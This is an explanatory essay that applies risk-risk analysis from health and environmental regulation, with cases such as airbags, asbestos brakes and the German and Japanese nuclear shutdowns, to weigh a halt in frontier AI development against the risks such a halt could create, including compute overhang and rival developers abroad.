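# Weighing a halt in AI development against the risks the halt would create

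## How a safety measure can create new risks

A halt in AI development would stop the training or research that makes frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, more capable. Its supporters fear that continued development could end in catastrophe, for instance if people lose control of AI systems or use them to build biological weapons. Many opponents fear the effects of the halt itself, such as an authoritarian government taking the lead in AI. Both fears can be sound at once. If they are, a government has to decide how to weigh the danger a halt would reduce against the dangers it would increase.

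Risk-risk analysis, a method for questions of this kind, comes from the regulation of health, safety and the environment, where a rule against one hazard has sometimes increased another. *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, by Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, describes it as a way to compare how policies change risks, including by moving them from one group of people to another. The paper applies the method to proposals for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which are closer in scale to a halt in AI development than the food additives and car parts in the early literature. The early cases are simpler, though, and show best how the method works.

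### Target and countervailing risks

In 1997 the US road-safety agency reported that since airbags were introduced in the 1980s, those on the driver's side had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers, and those on the passenger's side had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives these figures among his first examples of a measure that both protects and harms. The target risk is the one the measure aims to reduce, here death in a crash. A countervailing risk is one the measure increases, here death from the airbag.

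The driver's bag saved about 79 people for each one it killed, the passenger's bag about five. Counting lives alone, both were worth having. But the passenger's bag mostly saved adults and killed children, and a parent might refuse that trade-off even at five to one. Engineers could weaken the bags, which would spare some children but save fewer adults. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recalls two changes that could help both groups: bags that adjust to the person in the seat, and a requirement that children ride in the back. A redesign that lowers both risks is called a "risk-superior move". This term and the other two come from Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, the book of case studies that gave the field most of its vocabulary.

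Doctors have the longest experience with this problem, and they call harm caused by treatment iatrogenic injury. A Harvard team reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found such injuries in 3.7 percent of hospital stays. About one in seven was fatal. Doctors' errors accounted for fewer than three in ten of the injuries, and Wiener puts much of the blame on hospital departments that fail to share information. The reviewers had to separate harm caused by treatment from harm caused by disease, because the sickest patients tend to get the riskiest treatments and might have died anyway.

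The natural baseline for judging a halt is continued development at the present pace. A danger counts against the halt only to the extent that the halt makes it greater than it would have been under that baseline. Wiener applies this reasoning to workers who clean up toxic waste. Their countervailing risk is the danger of the clean-up minus the danger of the job they would otherwise have held. Similarly, a large cyberattack in the second year of a halt would not by itself show that the halt had made anyone less safe.

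A safety measure that creates a new risk can still be worth adopting if it reduces risk overall, and judging that requires an estimate of both the risk it reduces and the risk it creates. Seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars, and some drivers refuse to wear them for that reason, but nobody concludes that governments should ban them. Wiener thinks that three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm overall. He offers his long list of examples as evidence that side effects are common, without vouching for each one.

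### Four kinds of countervailing risk

The idea is older than *Risk vs. Risk*. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, credit Lester Lave's *The Strategy of Social Regulation* (1981) with first explaining it. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, collected more than a dozen cases from energy, food, medicine and transport. Graham and Wiener then sorted such cases by whether the new risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

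| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: a US ban on the sweetener cyclamate, a suspected cause of cancer, moved consumers to saccharin, another suspect | Risk substitution: a rule that children's pajamas contain the flame retardant Tris protected children from fire and exposed them to a possible cause of cancer |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer: equipment that cut the public's radiation dose from French nuclear plants raised the dose of the workers who installed and monitored it | Risk transformation: cleaning up a toxic waste site lowers the neighbors' risk of cancer and exposes workers to fatal accidents |

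An offset can cancel some or all of a measure's benefit, or even exceed it, as may have happened with the sweeteners. Saccharin looked more dangerous than cyclamate in high-dose animal tests, although nobody knew how dangerous either was to people. Canada banned saccharin and kept cyclamate, while the United States did the reverse. Whipple suggests this may be because US regulators considered the two substances several years apart and never compared them.

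A 1981 French study by Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani used measured radiation doses to assess nine systems for controlling the liquids and gases that nuclear plants release in normal operation. Eight of the systems exposed workers to more radiation than they spared the public, and two of them exposed workers to 400 times as much.

Because both sides of that exchange are radiation doses, an analyst can subtract one from the other. When the harms are of different kinds, someone has to decide how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of the other. Sometimes the amounts are so unequal that the exact equivalence hardly matters. One chapter of *Risk vs. Risk* examines proposals to put less chlorine in drinking water, which would lower the risk of cancer but let more waterborne disease through. According to *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty 1996), the chapter concludes that the added disease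 would probably far outweigh the benefit. In closer comparisons, the answer depends on how bad someone judges each harm to be.

Moving a risk from one group of people to another raises a question of fairness, even when the total risk falls. Whipple sees nothing inherently wrong with moving a risk from the public to workers, since the two groups differ in what they know about it, whether they agreed to it and whether anyone pays them to bear it. People outside a regulator's jurisdiction often have none of that knowledge, consent or pay. Esty explains that officials can easily disregard losses to a scattered group or to people outside their mandate, a problem Graham and Wiener call "omitted voice". A government that halted AI development at home could likewise shift risk onto people abroad who had no say in the decision.

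One measure can fall into several cells of the table. When a driver's airbag kills the driver, the death is an offset, while the passenger's airbag transferred risk from adults to children. A halt in AI development is a far larger intervention than an airbag, and its side effects may not all be of one kind.

Rascoff and Revesz prefer to sort the cases by how the harm arises. Some harms follow directly from the measure, as when removing asbestos from a school stirs up undisturbed fibers. Others arise because people switch to a substitute, as with the sweeteners, or because protection makes them careless. Whipple's example of carelessness is the American dam-building program. The dams stopped most floods, so people settled on the flood plains, and the rare flood that got past the dams did more damage than earlier floods had.

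This second way of sorting helps in judging the evidence, because the longer the chain between a measure and a harm, the more an analyst has to assume about how people will behave. Most of the dangers that critics attribute to a halt depend on what rival companies and foreign governments do, or on what developers do on the day the halt ends. That is no reason to dismiss these dangers, since people really did settle on the flood plain, but they need more support than a plausible story.

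### Money costs, lost income and co-benefits

The cost of a safety measure differs from its countervailing risks. Wiener explains the difference with a hospital. When a doctor treats one patient, another has to wait because time and drugs are scarce. But even if drugs were free and every patient got all the treatment available, some would still react badly to the drugs. A regulation can likewise be cheap and have dangerous side effects, or be expensive and have almost none. Better insulation, for example, saves money on heating but can trap polluted air indoors. If a halt wiped out part of the value of AI companies, the analyst should weigh that loss as a cost, not as a countervailing risk.

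An expensive regulation may shorten lives by making people poorer, because poorer households spend less on things that keep them well and die younger. Whipple cites an estimate by M. Harvey Brenner that a 3 percent fall in the trend of real income per head during the American recession of 1973–74 led to 59,996 additional deaths. The method behind this figure can't justify such precision, and Whipple stresses how imprecise such estimates are. By the same reasoning, a halt in AI development that slowed economic growth could cause deaths that no one would trace to the halt.

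Wiener does not count such deaths as countervailing risks. In his view, they restate a policy's monetary cost in terms of health, and any policy that lowers incomes causes them, including a rise in interest rates. Rascoff and Revesz object that government policies of every sort also have direct side effects on health, so analysts can't leave out an effect just because it isn't unique to safety regulation. They have a point about consistency, but Wiener's separation still guards against the common mistake of counting one loss twice, first in dollars and then in deaths. It also keeps analysts from assuming that they have dealt with a policy's side effects once they have converted its cost into deaths.

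Co-benefits, the opposite of countervailing risks, are reductions in other risks that a measure brings about incidentally. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust cleaned the air, as intended, and also reduced the number of people who died from exhaust fumes by accident or suicide. Rascoff and Revesz argue that risk-risk analysis systematically overlooks co-benefits and so leans against regulation. Wiener replies that the 1995 book had already called for counting both co-benefits and countervailing risks. If a halt in frontier AI development also gave workers more time to adjust to automation, the comparison should weigh that gain against the halt's countervailing risks.

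### Losing a technology's protective uses

Hazardous things often protect people too. Asbestos causes cancer, but it also made excellent brake linings for cars, so a ban might cause more road deaths. A US appeals court heard this argument in 1991. Sodium nitrite is a suspected carcinogen, but it prevents botulism in cured meat.

Losing a benefit of a technology creates a risk when the benefit was protection from harm. If a ban on asbestos raises the price of roofing, the loss is a cost, but if it lengthens the distance a car needs to stop, it raises somebody's risk of death. A driver who dies because the brakes gripped too late would have lived without the regulation, and so would a driver killed by an airbag that the law required.

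Such losses are easy to miss because the better a protection works, the less people notice the danger it prevents. Whipple observed that people in the 1980s had stopped thinking of botulism and whooping cough as serious threats, and that they were right only because nitrites and vaccines were controlling both.

Developers of frontier AI expect it to have protective uses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, a halt would delay the stronger defenses that later models might supply, and that delay would count as a countervailing risk. The analogy with brakes is limited, however, because engineers could test asbestos linings already in use against the alternatives,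 while the defensive value of a model that nobody has trained is a forecast. The same model might also help attackers, and existing models would remain available during a halt. The countervailing risk therefore includes only the loss of protection that further development would have added to what existing models and other tools provide.

### What a halt is, and who stops

A halt means stopping work that would make frontier AI more capable. Existing models could stay in use, and safety research that does not make systems more capable could continue, though people will disagree about which research that is. Under a slowdown, capabilities would keep rising, but more slowly.

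Halts differ most in who takes part. A single company can stop on its own, though the nearest recent example was only a delay. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a company that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would fall behind them.

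If a single country stops all the developers within its borders, its companies keep their positions relative to one another, but foreign developers can continue. To avoid this, a company or government can make its halt conditional, promising to stop if certain others do, or to stay stopped for as long as they do. Development continues until the others agree, so a conditional promise may never lead to a halt. In a verified international halt, every country with a serious developer stops, and each has some way to check the others. A conditional promise can also require verification. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

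An objection that is strong against one kind of halt can be weak against another. The fear that China would take the lead is a serious argument against a halt by the United States alone. If a verified halt also bound China, that objection would matter only if China could cheat undetected. The dangers to examine in that case are that inspections could fail and that someone would need considerable power to enforce them. A comparison between a halt and continued development therefore needs to specify the kind of halt.

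### Risk, bounded uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How far anyone can carry the comparison depends on what they know about the chances. In the strict sense of the word, risk means that an analyst can put a defensible probability on each outcome, as the airbag counts allow. Under bounded uncertainty a probability lies within a known range, and nobody knows where in the range. Studies of hospital admissions that earlier drug reactions had caused put their share at anywhere from 2 to 27 percent; someone who trusted those limits and knew nothing more would be in this position. Under deep uncertainty, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but cannot defend any probabilities for them. (In "target risk" and "countervailing risk" the word keeps its everyday sense and covers all of these.)

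The airbag agency could count deaths because cars kept crashing, and it could correct its rules as it learned more. Wiener argues that regulators couldn't learn this way from catastrophes that might end civilization, because these would be too rare and too destructive. He considers this the strongest case for taking precautions in advance, but adds that a precaution against one catastrophe may make another more likely, so someone still has to compare the risks. Frontier AI complicates the comparison further because, according to Amodei, the odds of disaster aren't fixed. They depend on what safeguards developers build and whether they hold back a model that looks unsafe. If so, no single number can describe the probability of catastrophe from AI, because it varies with how people go about the work, both without a halt and during and after one.

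### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday. That week, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) identified competition, profit and President Trump's resistance as obstacles. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than just slow down. In *Dario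 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judged the new commitments to be weaker than even slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating with China. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow.

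## How regulators compare the two sides, and how well it has worked

In 1995, Graham and Wiener set out a procedure for comparing the dangers of acting with those of not acting, which Wiener sums up as "confront, compare, innovate." Regulators first list the likely effects of every option, wanted or unwanted. Then they weigh the effects against one another, aiming to reduce overall risk, and finally they look for an option that lowers several risks together.

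### Listing the effects

Wiener, writing in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, sketched such a list for the shutdowns of 2020. Their target risk was infection. He listed depression and hunger among isolated people as risks of the shutdowns, and noted that fighting the virus could displace care for patients with other illnesses, such as heart disease. He counted cleaner air as a co-benefit.

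American fuel-economy standards show how one list can include effects of different kinds. The standards reduced the gasoline new cars burned per mile. But according to Esty's summary of Graham's chapter on them in *Risk vs. Risk*, people also drove more because driving was cheaper, kept old cars longer because new ones were more expensive, and had less protection in a crash because cars were smaller. An analyst who studied only fuel consumption could have found the first two effects but would have missed the loss of crash protection.

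Regulators have to list every option, including carrying on as before. For AI, the options are continued development, a slowdown and each kind of halt.

Regulators often leave some effects out of the comparison. Wiener blames narrow legal mandates, agencies that each regulate one kind of hazard, and mental shortcuts that make some dangers more vivid than others. To illustrate these shortcuts, Esty notes that the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill aroused far more passion than the burning of coal, even though coal's harm to the air is well documented.

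### The seven attributes

Once regulators have listed the risks, they need a way to judge which are worse. Wiener names seven ways in which risks differ: probability, severity, the number of people exposed, uncertainty, the type of harm, its timing, and how fairly it is distributed.

Probability here means how much a measure changes the chance of a harm over a stated period. A chance that looks small on one occasion can add up over many. According to newspaper figures that Wiener collected, California's police chased 8,074 suspects in 1994, and the chases killed 39 people. An officer deciding whether to follow one car has to consider about a 1 in 200 chance of a death, while the state's lawmakers have to weigh 39 deaths a year against any crimes the chases prevented.

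Severity covers how bad a harm is and whether anyone can recover from it. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) calls a threat catastrophic if it could kill at least tens of millions of people, and existential if it could end humanity. Some researchers hold that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed most people, because survivors might rebuild. On this view, even a small change in the chance of extinction matters, whether a halt raises or lowers that chance.

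Two risks can have the same estimated size but very different evidence behind them, such as a count of airbag deaths for one and a forecast about a machine nobody has built for the other. Acting only on the better-documented risk treats the other as zero. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. It is fairer to give a range for each risk and check whether the preferred option changes anywhere within those ranges.

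Differences in the type of harm caused as little difficulty with fish as with chlorinated water. Fish can carry traces of carcinogens, but according to the chapter on fish in *Risk vs. Risk*, the added cancer risk is minute compared with the protection from heart disease. A halt might pose a harder choice, which statistics on deaths can't settle, if it lowered the chance of an engineered pandemic but raised the chance that an authoritarian government would dominate the world.

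Timing matters because harms can occur years apart. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it in, while a failed brake can kill at once. Economists usually discount later effects, giving them less weight the further off they are. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a death 50 years from now counts for a little less than a quarter of a death today, and at 7 percent for about a thirtieth.

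The last attribute is distribution, meaning who bears the harm. Of the 39 people who died in the California chases, 12 were bystanders. Few people would judge the policy the same way if all 39 had been fleeing suspects. Esty mentions another common pattern, in which a well-organized neighborhood defeats a planned incinerator and the builder moves it to a neighborhood with less political influence.

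These seven attributes aren't combined into a single score. If one option is better on all seven, the choice is easy. Usually no option is, and the comparison mainly shows which judgments the decision depends on. Two people might agree on every estimate for a halt and still disagree about whether to halt because one of them cares more about deaths in the next decade.

### When to stop looking

Every side effect has side effects of its own, and an analyst could spend years tracing them. For example, a halt in AI development might delay a drug, the delay might keep some patients from working, and their absence might harm others.

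Wiener's rule is to study a further effect only as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the resources the study takes and the losses from waiting for it. In his 1998 article, he frames the same idea as keeping down the combined burden of deliberation and the errors that remain.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule would save 100 lives a year but has a one-in-ten chance of a side effect that kills 150 people a year, and nobody could detect the side effect once the rule was in force. Adopting the rule at once would save 85 lives a year on average (100 minus a tenth of 150). If a study first settled whether the side effect was real, the regulator could drop the rule if it was, which would raise the average to 90. But if the study delayed the rule by a year, an average of 85 lives would be lost in that year, and the extra five lives saved each year afterward would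 take 17 years to make up for them.

If instead the side effect could kill at most 80 people a year, the study would be worthless for this decision, because the regulator would adopt the rule whatever the study found. Many uncertain effects don't deserve attention because they couldn't change the choice.

For a halt, the rule favors studying the few dangers big enough to reverse the decision, such as a hostile government taking the lead, over compiling every possible harm. Delay also matters under the rule, because development continues while analysts work, along with whatever danger it carries. Halting first and studying later would expose people to the dangers of the halt in the meantime. But applying the rule requires at least rough probabilities, and for AI those are in dispute too.

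### What American law requires

The White House has required formal cost-benefit analysis of most economically significant regulations since the early 1980s, as Leiserson recounts in *Reforming regulation* (2026). The order that now governs the practice dates from 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The instructions for agencies are in Circular A-4, a guide from the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the president's office that oversees their analyses.

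The budget office issued the first version of Circular A-4 in September 2003, when John Graham, co-author of *Risk vs. Risk*, ran its regulatory review. It issued the second in November 2023, when Richard Revesz, co-author of the best-known critique of that book, held the same job. In *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump directed the office in January 2025 to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. The office did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and the 2003 version appears to still be in force in December 2026.

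Under the 2003 circular, agencies should consider a rule's important "ancillary benefits and countervailing risks" as well as its direct costs and benefits. The circular illustrates both with fuel-economy standards for light trucks, which may cut pollution from refineries but make the trucks less safe. Agencies may skip formal analysis of minor or highly speculative effects and should give priority to effects that could change the ranking of the main options. This is close to Wiener's stopping rule. The same standards of evidence apply to side benefits and side harms.

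In the 2023 draft, the budget office proposed replacing the phrase with "additional benefits and costs", arguing that the line between direct and indirect effects made no difference to the analysis. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, objected that the change was substantive. The wording hardly matters for a halt, since both versions call for counting effects on both sides.

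The discount rate could matter more. Under the 2003 circular, agencies use rates of 3 and 7 percent, with some latitude when effects reach future generations. The 2023 version set a default of 2 percent, at which a harm 50 years away counts for more than a third of what it would today. The return to the older rates therefore gives distant catastrophes less weight relative to immediate costs, whichever policy would cause the catastrophes.

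Trump's order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it set a cap below zero on the total added cost of new regulations for fiscal year 2025. Because the cap limits the cost of rules regardless of their benefits, a rule could pass a full comparison of risks and still conflict with the cap.

Circular A-4 would cover a halt only if an agency imposed one by regulation. Congress could pass a halt, or the president could negotiate one with other countries, without anyone preparing a cost-benefit analysis. Even an agency that did prepare one would find little help with disasters on this scale. Phillips-Robins surveyed the field in 2022 and found no public regulatory cost-benefit assessments of controls on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of people. He proposed an amendment under which agencies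 would quantify catastrophic risks and also defend their choices in words, because analysts can easily skew the result in either direction when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

Courts can also enforce the comparison. The leading case is *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the dispute over asbestos brakes. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all asbestos products, in stages over the following decade. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 with discounting, and cost $450 million to $800 million. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban.

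One of the court's reasons was that the law required the least burdensome measure that gave enough protection, and the agency had not properly assessed anything between a ban and no new rule. Another was that the agency had failed to weigh the dangers of substitutes, such as those for the brakes and for asbestos cement pipe. The pipe's replacement was plastic made from vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. The court wrote that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it. Once the companies had produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, the agency had to answer it, though the judges did not expect it to test every conceivable substitute.

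By similar reasoning, a regulator considering a halt would have to respond to serious evidence that the halt would strengthen a less careful developer, but would not have to refute every speculative scenario a company's lawyers might raise.

For more than two decades afterward, the agency did not ban another existing chemical under the same provision. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. The strict wording of the old law explains much of the delay, so the demand to consider substitutes was at most partly responsible. Still, the case shows that requiring a more careful comparison can leave the target risk in place for years.

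### What happened when governments halted nuclear power

Two governments stopped using nuclear power after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and economists later measured some of the effects. Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, 2019) estimates what would have happened if those reactors had stayed open.

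The economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict each plant's output under given conditions. They then used it to simulate the German grid with the lost nuclear power restored, and measured the effect of the closures as the difference between the simulation and what really happened. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the missing electricity. Using existing research on how air pollution affects death rates, the economists estimated that the extra pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

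They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, with pollution deaths making up more than 70 percent. Their 2022 journal version gave a lower figure, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, and deaths were still the largest part. Even high estimates of the savings from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were far below the cost.

The simulation's weakest assumption is that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast without the closures. If the closures sped up that growth, the study overstates the harm. The estimate for avoided accidents is also based on only a few events, so it is much less certain than the estimate for coal. But the gap between the two estimates is so wide that the accident figure would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

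Japan's reactors went offline over the 14 months after the Fukushima accident, and utilities burned more imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions and by much less in regions that had relied less on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use when prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 percent of its population.

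They set this figure beside 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. This is the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because no decision about the other reactors could help the evacuees, who were already dead or in danger. The shutdown could only prevent a second accident, and the study does not estimate how likely that was. The evacuation deaths were also largely a side effect of a safety measure. The study is much stronger as evidence that a halt can kill people in a way that few of its supporters had considered.

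It also shows how hard it can be to tell a cost from a countervailing risk. Higher electricity bills are a cost, but the deaths of people who could not afford heating seem to belong among the countervailing risks, even though they resulted from higher prices, because those people had lost a protection. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka's *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) found similar harm from a different cause. When the Japanese government urged people to save electricity during the shortage, many used less air conditioning, and deaths rose on very hot days.

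The closest match to an AI halt is a pause in research. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government withheld funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. The government commissioned a long assessment that forecast the risks and benefits of such work, but no study seems to have measured the pause's effects against a credible estimate of what would have happened without it. This would be hard to do because laboratory accidents that start a pandemic are so rare that three years without one prove very little, and nobody can easily identify a vaccine that arrived late because an experiment did not take place.

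The nuclear studies had two advantages that an AI study would lack. First, an electricity grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment, so when a reactor closes, either other plants have to supply the missing power or people have to use less, and economists could look up which happened. If an AI company stops training, nothing forces the total to balance, so its rivals may speed up, slow down or carry on as before.

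The second advantage was that the substitutes had measured death rates. Millions of people have breathed coal smoke and lived through cold winters, and epidemiologists have counted how many died. Nobody has a death rate for a model that a less careful developer trains because a more careful one has stopped. Without one, an economist who knew exactly how a halt had shifted development from one company to another still couldn't say how many more or fewer people had died as a result.

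Even with these advantages, the economists did not publish their first estimate until eight years after Germany decided on its closures. Germany had made that decision within months of the accident.

### Is the method biased against regulation?

A decade after Rascoff and Revesz complained that analysts neglect co-benefits, an EPA rule on mercury from power plants clearly illustrated their point. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million of benefits from cutting mercury and similar pollutants. But the same equipment also removed fine soot, and counting that co-benefit raised total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. An analyst who left out the soot would conclude that the rule cost far more than it was worth.

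Wiener replies that the method always called for counting co-benefits. He is right about the written procedure, and the 2003 circular also calls for it. In practice, a company facing a costly rule has a strong reason to pay for research on the rule's side harms, but often nobody has a comparable reason to pay for research on its side benefits. Esty reports a similar worry from the legal scholar Donald Hornstein, who thought that technical decision-making favors interest groups that can afford scientists, economists and lawyers. Esty answers that lobbyists can more easily distort a decision made without open analysis. Both could be true of AI. Developers can afford to document the harms of a halt, and they also hold much of the evidence about how dangerous their models are. Outsiders would need access to that evidence before an open analysis could correct the imbalance.

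Another charge is that the tradeoffs are often not real. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk-Risk Tradeoffs*, Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner (2008) argued that opponents of precaution had overstated how often it creates new risks. Precaution means acting against a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive. They also argued that regulators can avoid many of the real tradeoffs by examining the alternatives properly. Graham and Wiener replied in the same journal that the tradeoffs are common and well documented, citing examples such as injuries from prescribed drugs, deaths in lighter cars and the use of DDT against malaria. They also saw the search for side effects as a way to design better precautions, so the two camps are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests.

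Wiener had himself warned in 1998 that some claims of this kind were "no doubt exaggerated", such as claims about toxic-waste cleanups that ignore the dangers of the jobs the workers would otherwise do.

The example of lighter cars shows how long it can take to learn whether a tradeoff is real. In 2002 a majority of a National Research Council committee estimated that the shift to smaller and lighter vehicles, partly a result of the fuel-economy standards, had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. Two members dissented. *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion and Accident Fatalities* (Bento, Gillingham and Roth, 2017) later found that the standards had on balance saved lives, since a lighter car also does less damage to whatever it hits. So one of the field's standard examples may have had the direction of the effect wrong, even though the United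 States records every fatal crash. Claims about what rivals would do during a halt have much less data behind them and deserve at least as much suspicion, as do claims that a halt would bring large co-benefits.

In the 1990s many American environmentalists saw risk analysis as a covert way to deregulate. Esty thought they had some grounds for suspicion. The Contract with America, the Republican program for the 1994 congressional elections, called for every rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million to be analyzed against 23 criteria. He believed the purpose was to tie the EPA up in paperwork. But he told environmentalists to fight for better analysis instead of rejecting it, because officials who refuse to compare risks still choose between them, but with less information.

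Esty complained that the main advice in *Risk vs. Risk*, to "treat the whole patient", was too abstract to be very useful. An agency that Congress has told to protect drinking water can't treat the whole patient, however broadly its staff think. Esty preferred a proposal by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, for a small group of experts in the White House with authority across agencies. Graham and Wiener were warier of concentrating so much power. No international body has that kind of authority over AI, so for a halt that binds several countries, each government would have to compare the risks itself.

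## How a halt could bring back the danger it was meant to remove

Some side effects of a halt could bring back the target risk, catastrophe from AI. These side effects are called risk offsets if they fall on the people the halt was meant to protect, and risk transfers if they fall on others. If a halt cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points and its side effects added back eight, people would still be safer, but perhaps not by enough to justify the halt.

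### Overhang

During a halt on frontier training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better ways to use them. The computing power and ideas that build up form an overhang. When the halt ends, developers can use all of it at once, and AI may improve as much in a few months as it otherwise would have in years. Regulators and safety researchers would have less time to deal with each advance before the next.

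The best-documented part of this argument is that chips improve over time. PauseAI campaigns for a halt, but its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* lists ways one could fail. It quotes Nora Belrose, who notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, developers' money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year halt, but only about a third more after a one-year halt.

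Companies have also been spending more on chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a lab's total computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause can delay the last milestone in his model by as little as 5.2 months.

The supply of chips might not keep growing during a halt, since companies buy chips to make money and a halt could scare off investors. But if existing models stayed in use, customers would still be paying for chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Developers could switch the same chips back to training on the day the pause ended.

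Research on algorithms is harder to stop than the supply of chips because it is harder to monitor. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, worries that as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes a halt becomes more potent. Suppose, for example, that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. After a little over two years, someone with a tenth of the computing power that frontier developers had when they stopped could match what those developers could do at the time.

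Lifland considers a much smaller stop, in which a company delays pretraining by six weeks but continues the rest of its research. In his group's forecasting model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. Nobody has observed such an effect, but the estimate suggests that stopping one stage of the work achieves little if the rest continues.

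PauseAI replies that a halt should also cover improvements in chips and algorithms, and should end only when people know how to build AI safely. If it ended that way, a fast restart would be much less worrying. But PauseAI admits that limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce than limits on hardware. A halt could also end because a government withdrew from it. Lifland and colleagues warn that an international agreement could leave "dry tinder", a large stock of computing power that developers had not been using to advance AI. If the agreement collapsed, AI might improve extremely fast.

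An overhang doesn't obviously put AI ahead of where it would have been without the halt. A developer that restarts after five years is catching up to where continued development would already have been, so any added danger has to come from how fast it catches up. Carlsmith worries that society might not have adapted to the accumulated progress. People might cope better with a fast restart than with steady progress if they spent the halt improving safety methods and preparing institutions, but worse if they spent it waiting. There is good evidence that chips improve, but almost none about how people would use the time.

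### Developers outside the halt

If one developer stops, a rival may build the dangerous AI instead, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic raises this concern about China. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, the company urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, partly because of what an authoritarian government might do with a lead in AI.

A halt by one country is most useful while foreign developers are still behind. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months. They also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

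The second figure is longer because they think much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese developers use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Chinese developers would probably advance more slowly without new American models to learn from.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Only the forward-looking gap measures how long a government could halt before a rival caught up.

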